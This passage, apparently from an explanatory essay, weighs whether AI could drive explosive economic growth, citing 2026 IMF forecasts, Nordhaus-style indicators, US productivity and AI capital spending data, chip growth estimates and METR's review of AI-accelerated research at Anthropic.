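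*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that equations of this kind let improvements feed back instantly. In reality, people or AIs have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. The paper calls the time each round takes the generation time, and proves that output can't reach infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. It gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the researchers are AIs that work faster on faster computers. Computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so reaches infinity after four years.

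If no doubling can take less than three months, however, speed is only 32 times its original level in year four. It then doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This is still extremely fast, but speed never becomes infinite. The minimum time makes Davidson's estimate harder to reach, though not impossible. Making 27-fold progress in a year would require a more than fivefold improvement per generation if each generation took six months, but only a 2.3-fold improvement if each took three. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, may not need a new training run.

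There is less evidence about how research would respond to such a sudden increase in effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research away from steady growth as something economists still have to measure. Returns measured while researchers and chips increased together may not hold when the number of researchers rises 27-fold in a year and the number of chips available for their experiments hardly increases. If progress depends heavily on those experiments, the loop could slow long before it reaches the limits of software. 80,000 Hours describes a second camp, mostly economists, who expect software to contribute little and expect a more gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots.

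A surge in software would probably take time to raise economic output. Developers can run millions of copies of a new system as soon as they have trained it, but Forethought expects making millions of robots to take years, even once the design is perfect. In the meantime, the extra copies may run out of profitable work. 80,000 Hours imagines a point where everyone already has 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision, so another chip would earn less than it cost to make.

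But a rapid improvement in software is also the most likely way for a large gap to open between the number of AI workers and its ceiling. If AI takes twenty years to learn most jobs, companies can add chips and robots along the way, and the gap stays small. If it takes one year, almost none of those chips and robots will exist yet. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build them, which a curve fitted to ten thousand years of farming and industry can't predict.

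## Does current evidence show an acceleration?

Most of the accounts of growth in the earlier sections imply that the mid-2020s should look ordinary. The table shows the growth rate each implies for 2026 and when growth should pass 5% a year.

| Account of growth | Growth in 2026 | Growth passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's fitted curve | about 10% | around 2010 |
| Hyperbola that starts from 3% in 2020, with B at 0.55 | 3.3% | around 2044 |
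| Separate jumps (Garfinkel) | same as before | at the next jump, whenever that comes |
| Feedback restored by AI workers | same as before, or slightly higher | soon after AI can do most jobs |
| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti's historical pattern, United States) | about 2% | long after 2075 |

Only Roodman's curve makes a prediction for 2026 that one year of data can test. The other accounts differ mainly in how long ordinary growth can last.

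### World output

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These rates are close to the 3% starting point of the cautious forecasts and at most half the 7% starting point of Roodman's. His curve is now about seven percentage points too high.

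War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, so 2026 is not a normal year. An IMF official said that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down reserves and found other suppliers. The IMF also thinks that AI investment offset some of the damage. The war could therefore be masking a boost from AI, but not a large one. Even if the war had lowered global growth by a full percentage point, growth without it would be only about 4%.

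The forecast is sensitive to the choice of base year. With B at 0.55, world growth reaches 30% a year in about 2071 if the forecast starts from 2025's growth, and in 2079 if it starts from 2026's. In Davidson's growth multiplier model, the slower year would count as a permanent loss of speed, although the effects of some shocks, such as wars, fade.

A gentle acceleration would be hard to notice in American growth figures. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annualised growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. A month earlier, the official estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. This 0.9-point revision is three times the total rise that the hyperbola starting from 3% predicts from 2020 to 2026. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

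### Nordhaus's tests

Total growth is a late and noisy signal, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier ones. In a 2021 paper, he examined whether information technology is pushing the economy towards a "singularity", which he defined for his tests as growth above 20% a year.

In a typical run of the model described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, businesses shift towards machines as machines improve, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. A 10% improvement in all capital directly adds about 3% to output when capital earns 30% of income, and about 9% when it earns 90%. Growth therefore accelerates even though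 technology improves at a constant rate.

This mechanism differs from Kremer's loop, but economists can look for signs of it years before an acceleration. Nordhaus tested for seven such signs in American data up to 2014. Five tests were negative or unclear. The other two were positive, but the quantities they measured were rising so slowly that, on the trends of the time, they would take about a century to reach the threshold.

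*Tracking the economic singularity*, from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, has come closest to repeating Nordhaus's exercise. It keeps three of his indicators and adds nine others.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus, data to 2014 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for workers | Unclear | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
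| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the series |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |
| People spend a rising share of income on what computers make cheap | No | Not tracked |

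Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could raise or lower it. Companies may build many data centres before those produce much, which raises the ratio. But once growth depends on machines that keep getting better, each machine produces more and the ratio falls. So Nordhaus's negative result on this test was weaker evidence than it looked.

Of the twelve indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and the other six are neutral. The lab summarizes this as "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

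For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts the evidence as strong if the latest value is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations, so an indicator can pass by continuing to rise at its old pace. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in businesses' capital, and the lab describes each as continuing its historical upward trend. They show that the slow drift Nordhaus found has lasted another decade, not that it has sped up.

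The mild evidence comes from real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of how much capital consists of computers and software. Growth in output, output per hour and overall efficiency is neutral evidence. So the signs of change are mostly in what the economy uses and owns and in who gets paid, rather than in how much it produces.

One of the neutral indicators concerns machines that build machines. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately pays for capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. If that share were 100%, the industry could reproduce itself without workers. The share is flat or falling slightly.

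Nordhaus's tests suit an economy in which machines gradually take over, but they would give little warning if AI capabilities jumped within a year or two, because the income shares would change only after companies had started using the new systems.

### American productivity

Output per hour of work is perhaps the best measure of AI's early effects in the leading economy. It rose 2.1% in American businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

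The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in an op-ed described by Fortune (2026) that the gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Productivity has grown faster than before the pandemic, but its growth slowed in 2025 while companies were rapidly adopting AI. The period of faster growth also includes three years before ChatGPT came out.

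If it lasts, even this small improvement would bring 30% growth decades closer. With B at 0.55, an economy growing 1.5% a year needs about 115 years to reach that rate, and one growing 2.2% needs about 77. But seven years of slightly better figures can't show whether productivity has begun to accelerate or has moved to a higher steady rate. Jones and Tonetti's two simulated futures start at 2% and 4.2%, and recent productivity growth is much closer to the slower one's starting rate.

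Labour's share of business output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else, including capital. In Nordhaus's numerical example, growth starts to accelerate when capital's share exceeds about 80%.

### The investment boom

The clearest break with the past is in spending on AI itself. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5% of American GDP in that quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Most of the increase has come since the end of 2024. Spending on software has stayed on its old trend.

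An increase from 1.3% to 2.5% in under two years adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to spending. The contribution to American growth is much smaller, because a chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's output. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of AI-related goods weighed on growth in the third quarter and that data centres squeezed out home building. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow 10.7% in 2026 (Mint, *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*, 2026). World output includes both countries, and the boom has offset part of an oil shock there but has not raised the total.

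A data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not it earns back its cost. The IMF warns that this investment is running ahead of any widespread gain in productivity. If AI disappoints, companies could cut it sharply, and in one IMF scenario American shares fall 20% and world growth slows. Growth from building AI is therefore not yet evidence of the feedback in the hyperbolic models, in which machines have to produce enough to pay for more machines.

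If the spending that now makes up 2.5% of the economy kept growing by 84% a year while the dollar value of the whole economy grew by 5%, the spending's share would reach 25% in about four years. Long before then, either output would have to accelerate or the spending would have to slow down.

### Why computing can boom while output doesn't

The research group Epoch AI estimates that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that the number doubles roughly every nine months (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). It estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown even faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

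Part of that increase is a one-time gain from a new generation of chips. Raw computing power rose only 2.6-fold over the same year. The rest came from chips with more and faster memory, which lets them serve more agents at once. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. It expects growth to slow because it calculates that the next generation will bring only a 2.2-fold gain. These estimates are also theoretical. When Epoch tested a GB300 with an actual model, the chip ran at about half the calculated speed.

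Even so, a quantity that more than doubles every year looks hard to reconcile with a world economy growing 3%. One reason is that it started small. By Shulman's rough equivalence of one leading chip to one human brain, 20 million chips add 0.25% to the 8 billion brains already at work. At one doubling every nine months, they would match the human total in about six and a half years, around early 2033. (Many of the 20 million are older chips, which would push the date back a little.)

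The other reason is that doubling computing power has so far raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%, by Shulman's estimate. The table shows how much depends on this percentage. It assumes that AI now produces 1% of world output, everything else grows 3% a year, and the number of chips keeps doubling every nine months.

| Rise in AI's output when chips double | World growth in the first year | Years until growth reaches 10% | Years until growth reaches 30% |
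|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (a fifth of a doubling) | 3.2% | 27 | never |
| 41% (half a doubling) | 3.6% | 6 | 10 |
| 100% (a full doubling) | 4.5% | 2 | 3½ |

With the weakest response, AI's output grows 20% a year, so total growth can never exceed 20%. With a full doubling, the effect on world output would be obvious within two years. But in the first year, the three cases differ by little more than a percentage point, about the size of the oil shock.

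Shulman expects the response to move from the first row to the last once AI can replace people broadly. On this view, rapid growth in chips alongside ordinary growth in output means that AI can't yet do so, and output growth would accelerate within a few years of AI gaining that ability. Bottleneck tasks would keep the response weak for longer, and could weaken it again as AI's share of the economy rose. Decades of rapid growth in computing and ordinary growth in output would be consistent with bottlenecks, but much more than one decade would be inconsistent with expecting robots to match human workers by 2030.

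### AI research at twice the speed

The most striking new evidence on the feedback loop concerns the link from AI to AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that the models' scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

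METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which researchers mostly use as an assistant, but considers that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up on well-specified tasks. The article notes that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

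Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that sharing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling overall. If half of the work in developing a model became twelve times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, the unchanged half would limit the overall speed-up to a doubling.

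In that case, further acceleration would require AI to take over more kinds of research. METR found some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and has little confidence in that conclusion.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the findings suggest that, on a naive extrapolation, AI able to develop its own successors without people may be less than a year away. The hyperbolic equation also puts the explosion soon. If the pace of progress doubled smoothly between October 2025 and October 2026, that year was half of the time left as of October 2025, and the explosion would come in October 2027.

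If growth were hyperbolic, progress should also have been accelerating before the recent speed-up, but METR treats the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as steady in its comparison. A one-time doubling in the rate of progress would fit the published figures about as well as a hyperbola. Garfinkel raised the same objection to the long-run data, and this series covers less than three years.

A doubling also doesn't show that AI research has become self-sustaining. Extra effort speeds up progress for a while even when the return to research is low, so it takes more than one round of better software to tell a temporary speedup from a self-sustaining one.

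METR's finding also concerns a single company and an index of model ability whose points have no fixed economic value. If Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, the economy gets a better model a year earlier. Companies still have to find uses for the model, reorganise work around it and build enough chips to run it. World output could grow 3% a year during that time, though the faster the models improve, the less warning there is before growth changes.

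### What the odds look like now

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, well above the 10% floor from his two-step argument. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds. Since then, output growth has stayed ordinary while AI has improved very quickly, which should affect these estimates in different ways.

Normal economic growth today should only slightly lower the probability of a later growth explosion. Suppose someone thinks an explosion is 50% likely, and that growth in 2026 had a 90% chance of looking normal if an explosion is coming and a 99% chance if it isn't. Seeing normal growth then lowers their estimate to 48%. It would take a much longer period of normal growth, or normal growth after AI had clearly learned to do most jobs, to lower it substantially.

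Progress in AI bears mainly on whether AI will be able to replace workers, and experts have recently been too cautious on that question. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has gone much further than most economists. Satariano and colleagues report that he wrote that AI could bring "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". But evidence that AI will arrive sooner is little help in predicting how an economy will respond once it has arrived, and the forecast depends on both.

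The IMF's forecast of 3.4% growth in 2027 is little evidence against a later explosion, since almost nobody expects one by then. Long-term interest rates reflect investors' expectations further ahead, because lenders who expect to be much richer soon should demand higher interest. Stanford's lab finds that the real interest rate on ten-year American government debt is elevated, but not clearly outside its historical range.

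This makes it unlikely that investors are confident of an imminent explosion, but they could still think one is possible. In a rough calculation in which each doubling of income matters equally to people, certainty that incomes will grow 30% a year for the next decade, rather than 3%, would raise the ten-year interest rate by about 23 percentage points. A 10% chance of that growth would raise it by only about one point, because investors value extra money most in the futures where they are not rich. Expecting an explosion to begin in the 2040s would barely affect the ten-year rate.
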